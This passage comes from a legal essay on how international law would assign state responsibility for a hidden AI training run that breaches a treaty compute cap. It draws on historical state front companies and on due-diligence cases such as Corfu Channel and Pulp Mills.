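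Both approaches usually give the same result for a training run. If a ministry deployed the agent, the run is the state's. If the firm deployed it, investigators should ask whether the managers who gave it access to the chips were acting for the state. Another suggestion is that a highly autonomous system could itself count as an agent of the state under Article 8. That would mean treating software as a legal actor, which seems unnecessary when people bought the chips and concealed the cluster.

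### Five versions of the hypothetical case

In each version below, the firm is a private company under A's law and has no governmental powers, so Articles 4 and 5 don't apply unless investigators find that the firm depended completely on the state. Article 16 can apply to B or C only if the training run counts as A's conduct.

| What state A did | Is the run A's act? | Evidence that would decide it |
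|---|---|---|
| Gave the firm a subsidy | No, unless A used the money to direct the run (Article 8) | Grant conditions, or messages linking payment to this run |
| Held 60% of the shares through a state fund | No, unless A used its votes to bring about the run (Article 8) | Board minutes, voting instructions from a ministry, testimony from directors |
| Signed a classified contract with the firm | It depends on what A ordered or controlled (Article 8) | Technical requirements, progress reports, records of who approved the size of the run |
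| Ordered the firm to train the model | Yes (Article 8) | The order, or reliable testimony about it, and proof that the official was acting in an official capacity |
| Praised the model afterwards | No, unless A adopted the run as its own (Article 11) | Official statements and decisions accepting responsibility for the run |

The classified contract is the hardest case, because governments have legitimate reasons to keep defence work secret. Suppose A's defence ministry ordered a model that needed 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the draft treaty's threshold for a ban, and inspectors approved the run. The firm then secretly used 10^25 FLOP, twenty times as much, to train a different model for its own customers. According to the commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions doesn't generally assume the risk that a private party will carry them out unlawfully, so the secret run would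 be the firm's own act.

The result changes if the ministry demanded a level of performance that its own advisers expected to require 10^25 FLOP. If the ministry knew that the firm could deliver the model only by exceeding the cap, it in effect instructed the firm to do so, even if the contract doesn't mention the cap.

A firm might also exceed the limit while doing the work it was hired for, perhaps because a run went badly and the deadline was near. Judges would then have to decide whether the excess was incidental to the job the ministry gave it or clearly went beyond that job. If ministry staff effectively controlled the run from day to day, A would remain responsible even if the firm ignored an instruction to stop at the limit.

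An order from State A to the firm is the clearest legal ground for holding A responsible, even if A's cabinet knew nothing about it. If a department head gave the order in an official capacity, A is responsible even if the department head had no permission to give it. An order from a retired general or a ruling-party figure with no state post is less certain to count as A's, so investigators need to establish what authority that person actually had. An official who wants to be able to deny the order later will probably give it orally. Unless someone who heard it is willing to talk, investigators will have to infer the order from signs that the state was running the firm's work.

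## Recognising a state programme presented as a private company

An official can give a secret order without writing it down, but the work still needs money, staff, equipment and a building. If the AI firm in state A is a front for the government, the state must supply some of these, and the firm's records will probably be a poor match for its supposed business. Investigators can learn what to look for from four operations that were eventually exposed: a Soviet biological weapons programme, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, an American salvage ship and a Chinese hacking company.

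### Why a state uses a front

A front company lets a government deny responsibility. It can also buy goods that sellers or foreign licensing officials would refuse to a defence ministry, and hire people who would not knowingly work for an intelligence service. Its ordinary business gives neighbours and tax inspectors an explanation for a large building full of machines.

The disguise is hard to maintain, because the state has to support the firm without appearing to. A commercial firm lives on sales, loans and investment. If it spends much more than these bring in, it must have another source of money, and investigators can estimate how much:

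unexplained money = spending − sales − identified investment and loans − savings used

Suppose the AI firm spent $120 million in a year. It earned $20 million, raised $35 million from investors it can name and used $5 million of its savings. Somebody else supplied the remaining $60 million.

A state that wants a particular result from a private firm has to tell it what to do (intelligence agencies call this tasking), and someone has to report back. The state may lend the firm specialists who keep their military rank or ministry post. Soldiers or security officers may guard the site. Because the state wants the result for itself, the firm might never try to sell it.

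### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1973 and 1974, before the treaty came into force in March 1975, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for biotechnology and medicines. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), the Soviet government regarded the treaty as worthless and didn't believe that the United States would give up its own weapons.

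Davis, who had worked on the programme for British defence intelligence, counts 52 Biopreparat sites with at least 50,000 employees, although other estimates put the workforce at 30,000 to 40,000. The defence ministry's own weapons laboratories, which continued to operate alongside Biopreparat, probably employed another 15,000. Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years and could produce agents such as anthrax and plague by the hundreds of tonnes.

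The state's control of Biopreparat was obvious from the inside. A general ran it and had direct access to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Many of its senior staff came from a defence ministry bureau, and the ministry supervised the work. Outsiders saw factories that made real medical products. According to Davis, civilian work never took up much more than 15% of the activity at any site, but even that was enough to explain why the sites had fermenters and microbiologists.

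Western governments had one early warning in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. That year a senior British official still described the threat from biological weapons as "nebulous".

The cover failed in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a programme about ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Britain and the United States protested to Moscow in May 1990, and Biopreparat helped write the Soviet reply. Its deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, took the text to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. A presentation by CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, quotes Alibekov's account, in which Karpov said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".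 The story depends on one man's memory, but it suggests that when a government denies a violation, it is useful to ask who drafted the denial.

In January 1991 a British and American team secretly visited four sites. Their hosts had emptied laboratories of equipment and cleaned the production tanks, and they answered questions with denials or evasions. The team left with strong suspicions but no proof. Alibekov moved to the United States in 1992, took the name Ken Alibek and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. He had worked at headquarters and Pasechnik at an institute, so their agreement was much better evidence than either man's word alone.

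Russia admitted violating the Biological Weapons Convention in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in January that the country had been slow to implement the convention, and in April he banned offensive work. In May he said military research had caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. Russia then told the United Nations that an offensive programme had existed until March 1992.

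Russia's new government admitted its predecessor's violation but didn't let anyone confirm that all of it had stopped. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a programme of visits. A minister told the UK Parliament that British and American officials went to four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994. But Russia kept them out of the defence ministry's laboratories, and in 1999 Davis still considered those laboratories' capabilities largely unknown.

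### What the Swiss state knew about Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made cipher machines, which governments around the world bought to protect diplomatic and military messages. Its nationality helped sales because customers associated Switzerland with neutrality. In 1970 American and West German intelligence secretly bought the company. It sold some customers "weak" machines, whose encryption its owners could break with realistic effort. German intelligence withdrew at the end of 1993.

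The best account of what Swiss officials knew is GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the parliamentary committee that oversees the country's intelligence services. The federal police heard the essential facts in 1977, when Crypto AG's former head of research told them that German and American intelligence owned the company and ordered the weaknesses in its machines. Army specialists then took until 1982 to obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. They noticed that its circuits didn't match the user manual, but they could neither prove tampering nor rule it out.

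The police tried again in 1994, after Iran had held one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, for nine months and accused him of spying. They questioned Bühler and 20 other current and former employees and board members. Only two could report any manipulation, and the rest had only heard rumours. The police traced the company's ownership to a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, but closed the inquiry in 1995 without identifying the owners.

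Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known who they were since the autumn of 1993. It wanted to break the weak machines itself and to stay on good terms with the Americans. When the police asked, it replied that it had no evidence of foreign intelligence services behind the company. A briefing note in March 1994 also kept the truth from the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger.

| Part of the Swiss state | What it knew |
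|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | The true owners and the weak machines, from autumn 1993; only its head and one or two others knew |
| Federal police | An insider's allegations from 1977, but never the owners' identity |
| Justice minister | The police's inconclusive findings of 1994 and 1995 |
| Defence ministers | Nothing from the intelligence services until August 2019 |
| Parliamentary oversight committee | Police updates in 1994, but nothing about the intelligence service's knowledge until November 2019 |

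According to an internal American history of the operation, the company revealed its owners to Georg Stucky, a politician on its board, and Stucky told Villiger. Stucky denied having known. Villiger thought that he and Stucky had probably discussed the company, but he didn't remember hearing who owned it. The GPDel couldn't establish what the two had said to each other.

The secrecy continued after the people who began it had left. The intelligence service merged with its domestic counterpart in 2010, and the new agency's first director heard about the weak machines that year. In 2017 he refused to take a written note from his staff explaining how Switzerland could exploit the machines. The committee concluded that he had evaded his responsibility and kept the department's political leadership from dealing with the issue.

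The committee also held that Switzerland shares responsibility for Crypto AG's activities, because its intelligence service had come to act by mutual agreement with the Americans. This is a parliamentary judgement, not a ruling under international law. Experts disagreed about whether the affair had violated Swiss neutrality. Laurent Goetschel, a political scientist, told Swissinfo that the question mattered only if the authorities knew, but whether they knew depends on which authorities are meant.

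An intelligence service is part of the state, so a minister's honest ignorance doesn't prove that the state was ignorant. If state C's energy ministry says it had never heard of the 2,000 chips, investigators should ask C's police, customs and intelligence services whether they had. They should also ask for operational files. The surviving minutes of meetings between Swiss defence ministers and their intelligence chiefs contained nothing about Crypto AG. The committee found its evidence in a former military bunker, where the old service had stored its most sensitive papers. The agency's director had been in office for more than a year before he learned of the collection.

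### The Glomar Explorer

In March 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying three nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, and the CIA decided to raise it from a depth of about 5,000 metres. A ship large enough for the job would attract attention, so the CIA arranged for the billionaire Howard Hughes to present the ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, as his own vessel for mining lumps of manganese ore from the deep seabed.

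Hughes's company suited the CIA because it was privately owned and had no outside shareholders, as Marine Technology Magazine (2025) explains. This meant no outside investor could ask when the mine would make a profit. A 1974 memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, quoted by Gizmodo, recommended deep-sea mining partly because the industry was new. The CIA also paid for research into whether such mining could be profitable, according to the ocean-science blog Southern Fried Science.

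Some of the ship's builders believed the story. *Submerged* (Milgrom, 2020) describes how Chuck Cannon, an engineer recruited to work on the hull, heard that Hughes wanted to mine manganese. The Soviet navy watched the ship almost continuously for nearly two weeks in July 1974 but did not stop the work. In August the crew brought up part of the submarine, although most of it had broken off and fallen back.

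The money should have been the clearest sign of a state project, but a rich man's gamble on a new industry might also lose a fortune before it sold anything. *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010) gives cost estimates of up to $500 million in 1974 dollars for a venture that had sold no ore. AI start-ups offer similar cover, since investors expect many of them to spend heavily for years before making a profit.

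A burglary in June 1974 led to the exposure. Thieves broke into the offices of Hughes's Summa Corporation and stole a document that connected him to the CIA and the ship. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* recounts that the agency asked the FBI for help, and the FBI brought in the Los Angeles police. The search started rumours, and the *Los Angeles Times* published a first report in February 1975.

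Defence Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to admit the basic facts because a denial would be implausible. CIA director William Colby argued that confirmation would pressure Moscow to respond, and President Ford took Colby's advice. When a journalist later requested documents, the agency said it could "neither confirm nor deny" having any. Governments have used the same formula ever since. A government may refuse to comment because the allegation is true, or because it never discusses intelligence matters, so investigators can infer very little from its silence alone.

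### i-Soon and hacking for hire

The Chinese company i-Soon, founded in Shanghai in 2010, looks more like an ordinary contractor than Crypto AG or the *Glomar Explorer*, which each served a fixed plan. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, which a New York court made public in March 2025, alleges that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's security and police ministries and charged them roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The company had more than 100 employees at times and took in tens of millions of dollars in 2021.

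Prosecutors say that i-Soon hacked some targets at the ministries' direct request. In December 2016, a police officer in Chengdu allegedly ordered an attack that temporarily shut down the website of a New York newspaper critical of the Chinese Communist Party. In other cases i-Soon broke in on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer.

These two ways of working have different legal consequences. If prosecutors can prove the Chengdu order, the attack was China's act under the rule on instructions. A hack that i-Soon hoped to sell was the company's own act, at least until an official took it over. One alleged operation changed from the second kind to the first. Company employees got into about 200 email accounts at an American religious organisation and offered the ministries access, and at least one agency then gave further directions.

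An AI firm could likewise exceed the cap without any order because it expects the defence ministry to buy the model. Investigators therefore need to know when the ministry first heard of the project and what it told the firm to do next.

SecurityWeek's *US Indicts China’s iSoon ‘Hackers-for-Hire’ Operatives* notes that an unknown person put i-Soon's internal documents online about a year before the charges. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States charged twelve people, including police officers and company employees, in the hacking cases it announced in March 2025. China denies sponsoring hacking, and no court has tried the allegations against i-Soon. The leaked documents support the view that the company depended on state contracts, but each alleged order still needs separate proof.

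### How long the secrets lasted

| Operation | Start | How it came to light | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 1974 | A defector told British intelligence in 1989; Russia admitted the programme in 1992 | 15 years, then 18 |
| Crypto AG | 1970, when the two intelligence services bought it | Journalists obtained the internal history and published parts of it in February 2020 | 50 years |
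| *Glomar Explorer* | 1969 | A burglary led to press reports in early 1975 | Less than 6 years |
| i-Soon | 2016, the first year in the indictment | Someone leaked its documents in February 2024 | About 8 years |

Insiders or stolen papers exposed all four cases. Inspectors played no part in three of them, and in the Soviet case they arrived only after a defector had told them where to look. The hypothetical training run takes 146 days, so it would probably end long before anyone exposed it this way, leaving investigators to work from old records.

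Sincere denials from staff are also weaker evidence than they seem. Cannon and most of the people the Swiss police questioned could have passed any such interview. Engineers at an AI firm would usually know how large a training run was, but they might not know who had asked for it.

These four cases can't show how often such disguises succeed, because the table includes only fronts that were exposed. The best-run fronts may leave fewer traces.

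### Signs to look for in an AI developer

A front company is harder to recognise in AI training than in biological weapons production. Tonnes of plague bacteria at a drug company point to a weapons programme, because no drug company has a commercial reason to produce them. But a private AI developer has an obvious reason to train the most capable model it can, and the hardware looks the same whether the company or a state ordered the training run.

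Close ties to government are also normal in the industry. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Chinese developer Zhipu raised money that year from funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. France's public investment bank holds shares in Mistral, and an Abu Dhabi state fund has invested in OpenAI. Even an executive's military rank is weak evidence of a state programme, since in June 2025 the US Army commissioned four current and former technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve.

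| Sign | Lawful explanation | How much it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies or a state investor | Ordinary industrial policy | Ambiguous |
| A defence contract, even a secret one | Armed forces buy AI like any other large customer | Ambiguous, unless the work requires a run above the cap |
| Large spending with no identified source | A private investor who wants to stay anonymous | Strong if the money leads to a ministry that hid the payment |
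| Officials or soldiers among the staff | Reserve service, or a career change | Ambiguous, unless a ministry still pays or commands them |
| Secret instructions from officials | Classified but permitted work | Strong if they concern the hidden run |
| Guarded premises | Protection of trade secrets or classified contracts | Ambiguous, unless officials use the guards to keep out treaty inspectors |
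| A model the firm never sells | Failed research, or a model for internal use | Ambiguous, unless a state agency has the model and the firm can't use it |
| Owners nobody can trace | Privacy or tax planning | Ambiguous; the owner may also be a foreign state |
| Officials who mislead their own police about the firm | A mistake, or poor communication between agencies | Strong evidence of knowledge, weaker evidence of direction |

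A sign is useful to the extent that it is more common among fronts than among lawful developers. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer is a front. If 90% of fronts have defence contracts but so do 60% of lawful developers, finding a contract raises that chance to only about 7%. Now suppose half of all fronts employ people whom a ministry secretly pays, compared with 1% of lawful developers. Finding such people would raise the chance from 5% to about 72%. Nobody has measured the real percentages, but the example shows why one fact that is rare among lawful developers can be stronger evidence than several that are common among them.

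Adding up ambiguous signs can also mislead, because the signs usually aren't independent. Three signs as weak as the defence contract would raise the suspicion to about 15% if they were independent, but a firm with a secret defence contract will normally also need guarded rooms and staff with security clearances. An investigator who counts these as three separate signs is largely counting the contract three times.

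For the AI firm in state A, the most useful evidence is probably what happened to the finished model. If the firm put it into a product and kept the revenue, it had a commercial reason for the run, and the state fund's $60 million may have been an ordinary investment. If a defence laboratory holds the only copy and the firm never tried to earn anything from it, A has much more to explain. That still wouldn't prove that A ordered or controlled the run, because the laboratory could have bought the model afterwards. Investigators would also need payment records and messages from before training began. Even if those show that A's officials had no part in the run, the officials may still have to explain why they didn't prevent it.

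## Testing whether the state did enough to prevent the violation

Even if the payment records and messages show that A's officials neither ordered nor controlled the run, States A, B and C may still have broken the treaty by failing to exercise due diligence. Serbia's responsibility over Srebrenica rested on such a failure, as did Iran's in the first days of the embassy occupation.

### What an accuser has to show

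International courts have no fixed checklist for due diligence, but five elements recur in their judgments.

| Element | What it means for the hidden run |
|---|---|
| A duty | The state promised to prevent such runs |
| A foreseeable risk | The state could expect some firms to try |
| Knowledge | Officials knew about the run or the risk, or should have known |
| Capacity | The state had the means to find the run or stop it |
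| A failure to act | The state left out a measure that a reasonable government would have taken |

The first two cause little difficulty once a treaty is in force. A state that joins has accepted the duty, and it can hardly claim that evasion was unforeseeable when the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids specific methods of it, such as rotating chips among sites.

Most disputes will be about knowledge. A state has actual knowledge if its officials knew, and constructive knowledge if they should have known. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. By that reasoning, C could have to look for hidden clusters even if it did not know about this one. However, the court was interpreting the Genocide Convention, and it warned that duties of prevention differ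 between treaties.

The three states differ in capacity. C could enter the building, while A could only question the firm and demand its accounts. The court also held in the Srebrenica case that a state can't excuse itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. A therefore can't justify doing nothing by arguing that only C could cut the power.

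### The mines in the Corfu Channel

The leading case on proving what a state knew arose from mine explosions in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers were sailing north through the strait when the destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine in Albanian waters. The *Volage* hit another while towing her. The explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 mines in the channel, which the Royal Navy had swept in 1944 and checked again in early 1945.

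In *The Corfu Channel Case* (International Court of Justice, 1949), Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines itself, but it offered no evidence, and Albania had no navy. Britain mainly argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's agreement. A former Yugoslav officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers shortly before the explosions. The judges held that his evidence was not certain enough for so grave a charge, and they never found out who laid the mines.

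Britain also argued that whoever laid the mines could not have done so without Albania's knowledge. The court refused to presume this. It held that a state's control of its territory does not prove that the state knew, or ought to have known, about an unlawful act there. That control also does not shift the burden of proof, so Albania did not have to prove that it had not known.

But the court recognised that this control also puts the victim at a disadvantage. Britain couldn't question Albanian coastguards or read their logs, so the judges let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. They also said that a state in Albania's position may have to give an explanation, and can't just reply that it knows nothing.

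Some of the evidence came from Albania's own conduct. It had watched the channel closely since at least May 1946, when a coastal battery fired towards two British cruisers. In the two weeks before the explosions, lookouts had orders to report every movement in the channel. After the British swept the mines in November, Albania protested to the United Nations about the sweep but not about the minefield, even though laying mines there without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Albania also held no inquiry into the explosions, although Greece set one up immediately.

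The rest of the evidence concerned what the lookouts could have seen. Naval experts appointed by the court estimated that the minelayers had needed two to two and a half hours and had passed within about 500 metres of the shore. In January 1949, two of the experts went to Albania and tested what lookouts could detect on a moonless night, using a small, blacked-out motor vessel. From one lookout post, observers heard its engine at 1,800 metres and could still see it at about 1,900 metres.

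The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have told shipping about them and warned the British squadron. Even if the minelayers had come only the night before, Albania had almost two hours to give a warning, because lookouts reported the warships at about 13:00 and the first mine exploded shortly before 15:00. Albania did nothing, and the court held it responsible for the deaths and the damage.

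The court also ruled that Britain's November sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, because Britain had carried it out in Albanian waters without consent. The judges still relied on the mines it found. A court might similarly hold a government responsible for hacking into a data centre in state C to prove a violation, but still use the evidence.

### Applying the case to state C

The 2,000 chips in C's territory do not prove that C knew about the run. An accuser would need facts like those about the Albanian coast. Relevant facts include whether C's energy regulator had approved the site's power connection, whether a labour or fire inspector had walked through the site, and whether C responded to another government's reported suspicions by opening an inquiry or only by complaining about foreign spying.

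Investigators could also copy the experts' night-time test. They could have C's inspectors carry out their usual checks on a data centre about the size of the real cluster, and see whether those checks reveal who is using the chips and roughly how much computation they perform. If so, C's claim that it missed the real cluster looks doubtful. If not, the claim becomes more believable, but C has to explain why its usual checks were so weak.

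The inference that the state knew will often be weaker than it was in *Corfu Channel* in 1949, because a lookout can see a ship laying mines, but a server hall running a forbidden job looks the same from outside as one running a permitted job. *Corfu Channel* also left undecided what a state owes when it merely should have known, since the court found that Albania did know. In later cases, courts have answered much of that question by considering what a government must do before it is aware of any particular violation.

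### What a diligent government does

In the *Pulp Mills* case, Argentina sued Uruguay for authorising two privately owned mills on the river between the two countries. Under a 1975 treaty, each country had to protect the water and tell a joint river commission about such projects. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and consult before it authorised the mills. But the court also found that Argentina had not proved that the one mill built was polluting the river unlawfully.

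The court explained that due diligence requires a state to pass suitable laws and to exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", which includes monitoring private operators. If a project could seriously harm a shared resource, the state must also assess the project's likely effects beforehand. So even if C had a statute banning training above the cap, it would still have to show that someone enforced it.

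A year later a chamber of the sea tribunal considered mining on the international seabed, which private companies may do only with a state's sponsorship. Nauru, a Pacific island state of roughly 10,000 people, had prompted the request for an opinion. It wanted to sponsor a company but could not afford a huge bill if the company caused damage. The seabed rules give sponsoring states a "responsibility to ensure" that the companies they sponsor comply.

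In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the judges read "ensure" as an obligation of conduct that requires the state's best possible efforts. They saw this as a middle position, because it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a private company but unsatisfactory to excuse the state just because the company's conduct isn't its own. The 2015 opinion on fishing followed the same reading.

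The tribunal separated this duty from what it called direct obligations, which a state owes regardless of what the company does. For example, a sponsoring state must help the International Seabed Authority monitor mining. A compute treaty would also have direct obligations, since C would have to submit its register of clusters even if every firm in the country were honest.

The tribunal held that rich and poor sponsoring states have the same general duties, so Nauru did not get a lighter standard. It reasoned that mining companies would otherwise set up in countries with weak rules and create sponsoring states "of convenience". Many AI firms would presumably do the same, renting chips in a poorer country if that let them train under easier rules. The tribunal did accept that a state's scientific and technical capabilities can affect what precaution requires of it.

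Reasonable measures for C would start with tools that governments already have. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring owners to report every cluster above 16 H100s, checking distributors' sales records, interviewing technicians who build data centres, and calling in the police where someone seems to be hiding chips.

C could also require cloud companies to help prevent violations. *From Compute to Coercion*, which addresses hostile uses of AI that fall short of armed force, proposes that states meet their due diligence obligations by regulating companies that supply computing power. Depending on the risk and on how much control a company has over its customer, the law could require it to identify customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activity and suspend access. The state would still bear the duty under international law. A company that ignored these rules would break C's law,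 and C would have to show that it had tried to enforce them.

### How the standard rises with the risk

No government can inspect everything, so it matters how much diligence a court will expect. ITLOS held in 2011 that the standard must be stricter for riskier activities. Looking for minerals, for instance, requires less supervision than digging them up. The standard can also change over time, as new knowledge shows that measures once thought sufficient are not.

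Both international courts have since applied a strict standard of due diligence to climate change. In 2024 the sea tribunal called for a stringent standard because of the "high risks of serious and irreversible harm" to the oceans, according to IISD's *ITLOS Clarifies State Obligations Under UNCLOS in Relation to Climate Change*. Clifford Chance's *ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) reports that the International Court of Justice also described the required diligence as stringent, in a unanimous opinion in July 2025.

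The 2025 opinion is especially relevant to private training runs because states' duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gases includes regulating private actors, as Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations* notes. Private ownership of power stations doesn't excuse a government, which may be responsible for failing to regulate them even though the emissions are not its own act.

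How strict the standard should be for AI depends partly on how dangerous the training run is thought to be. Scher and colleagues fear human extinction. C's lawyers might argue that 10^25 FLOP is only about three times what DeepSeek used for a model that anyone can download, and that nobody died as a result. This is a weak defence to the violation itself, because C accepted the cap when it joined, but it is a stronger argument about how many inspectors C should have hired.

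Scientific doubt would not fully excuse C. The 2011 opinion made precaution part of due diligence, so a state fails in its duty if it ignores plausible signs of a risk only because the science is incomplete.

C's position gets harder over time. As algorithms improve, the same model needs fewer chips, so each chip that C overlooks matters more, which is a reason for stricter checks. But a smaller cluster is also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that finding data centres with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. The hypothetical cluster is already towards the difficult end of that range. A court should therefore expect C to improve its methods each year, but it can't infer much just from C having missed a small cluster.

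### Does the draft require effort or success?

The argument so far has assumed that the treaty requires adequate efforts. The draft's wording also supports reading the treaty as imposing an obligation of result, which a state breaches whenever the forbidden act happens, however hard it tried to prevent it. The choice between the two readings could decide the case against C.

| Subject | What each state promises in the draft |
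|---|---|
| Superintelligence | It "prohibits and prevents" development within its borders and jurisdiction |
| Training above the cap | It will "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do it |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | It "ensures" that they all stand at declared sites |
| Smaller groups of chips | It makes "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone combines them |
| Register of clusters | It submits one and keeps it "updated and accurate" |
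| Forbidden runs that it discovers | It reports and halts them |

The best textual argument for an obligation of result is that the treaty promises only reasonable efforts on smaller groups of chips, and the drafters could have used the same wording in the neighbouring paragraph on large clusters if that was all they wanted there. The treaty's purpose also supports this reading, and lawyers normally interpret a treaty in the light of its purpose. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues explain that they made the central commitment stronger than the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because nobody, anywhere, can be allowed to succeed "even once".

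However, "ensure" has a settled meaning in a closely related setting. The sea tribunal read it as a duty of conduct in 2011 and again in 2015, so negotiators who wanted something stricter would have known to say so. "Permit" is weaker still, because in ordinary English a person doesn't permit something they have no idea is happening. *Corfu Channel* made the knowledge requirement explicit, since the state had a duty not to "knowingly" allow the harmful use. The draft doesn't include that word, so its promise may also cover a state that should have known, but that falls far short of liability without any fault.

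The duty to report and halt a run also fits better with an obligation of conduct. The drafters evidently expected that a government might discover a forbidden run already under way. Under an obligation of result, that government would have broken the treaty before it knew about the run, and reporting it would mean admitting the breach. Some officials would then prefer not to look for such runs, or not to report the ones they found.

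On balance, the training ban is best read as an obligation of conduct. The promise about large clusters probably is too, although the contrast with "reasonable efforts" makes that much less certain. The register is different, because the state itself must submit it, and a list that omits 2,000 chips is inaccurate whatever the reason. The draft requires an update at least every 90 days, so at least one would fall due during a 146-day run. C's lawyers would reply that a government can list only what a diligent search has found, which is a fair point about blame but doesn't make the register accurate.

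### What each reading does to the hypothetical

At 40% utilisation, the 2,000 chips pass the 10^22 FLOP reporting threshold in about three and a half hours and the 10^24 FLOP threshold for the ban on the fifteenth day. The table shows how the main promises would apply to the three states, leaving aside the register.

| What happened | Obligation of conduct | Obligation of result |
|---|---|---|
| C never asked data centres about their customers | C is in breach | C is in breach |
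| C inspected the site, but the operator showed it convincing false records | Probably no breach | C is in breach |
| C found the run on day 40, reported it and stopped it | No breach if its earlier checks were adequate | C is in breach, because the run had passed the ban |
| A required firms to report training abroad and audited them, but this firm lied | Probably no breach | A is in breach if the work counts as within its jurisdiction |
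| B had no system for noticing large chip purchases | B is probably in breach | B is in breach if the cluster stood undeclared on its territory before export |

A careless government is in breach under either reading, but a diligent one is in breach only under a duty of result. In practice, the choice of reading will also matter when evidence is missing. If C's inspection files have disappeared, an accuser relying on a duty of conduct must build a circumstantial case like the one in *Corfu Channel*. Under a duty of result, the accuser needs to prove only that the chips and the training run were in C's territory.

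This makes the stricter rule attractive to anyone who expects governments to destroy files. Under that rule, though, C gains no legal protection from spending money on inspectors, so the finding against it would not show whether it had been careless. Other governments would have to determine that separately before deciding how to respond.

Members could act against the firm under either reading. The draft's article on protective measures covers a state "or other actor", so they could respond to the hidden cluster even if C had done everything the treaty required.

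### Is there a duty without a treaty?

This question matters most if C never joined, but it currently matters for every state because no cap is in force. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI development. They start from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against potentially irreversible harm. They consider it a general principle of international law that now extends beyond the environment. They combine it with the human right to life, which can require governments to act against threats to life. Since nobody can rule out that AI will cause human extinction, they conclude that states must act.

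Their premise about the risk doesn't require showing that catastrophe is likely. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They also acknowledge that scientists have no consensus on the danger.

The legal premise is easier to challenge. Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. In 2011 the sea tribunal saw only a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. The right to life is also difficult to apply, because a state normally owes human rights duties to people under its jurisdiction, whereas a dangerous model could harm people anywhere. Precaution can also be a reason not to delay AI, if the delay would hold back life-saving medicines.

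The duty to prevent significant environmental harm across borders offers a stronger basis. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* reports that the court confirmed in 2025 that this duty exists in customary law, applies to the climate, and is owed to the international community as a whole. But the duty concerns environmental damage, and climate change has decades of agreed science behind it. Applying the duty to a model that has not yet harmed anyone would be a considerable step for a court.

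Even that step would not establish a cap, because a state could regulate AI by licensing developers or testing their models without limiting computation. In the *Nicaragua* case, the court said that international law doesn't restrict a state's level of armaments unless the state has accepted a restriction. It would be odd if C were free to build missiles but had implicitly accepted a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

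A narrower duty is easier to defend. If C learns that a firm on its territory is about to use a model to attack another country's hospitals, the *Corfu Channel* principle requires C to act, even if it has signed no agreement. The size of the training run alone would not create that duty.

### Does blame come too late?

All of this may seem useless against the danger a cap is supposed to prevent. If a secretly trained model killed millions of people, a judgment against C ten years later would be no comfort. It might not even lead to compensation, because the 2011 opinion required proof that the state's own failure had caused the damage. The opinion also accepted that a diligent sponsoring state did not have to cover what the company could not pay, and a firm set up for one training run would have very little money.

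A state can break the duty before any harm occurs. Under the seabed convention, a sponsoring state is liable only if there is damage, but ITLOS described this as an exception to customary law, under which a state can be responsible for breaking an obligation even if nobody suffers material damage. For example, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its duty to consult Argentina, although it found no unlawful pollution.

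A compute cap requires the state to prevent the training run itself, so C's failure would be complete on the fifteenth day, while the model was still unfinished and had harmed nobody. Its failure to register the cluster could come even earlier. The Srebrenica judgment appears to point the other way, since the court held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, but in that case the event to be prevented was the genocide itself.

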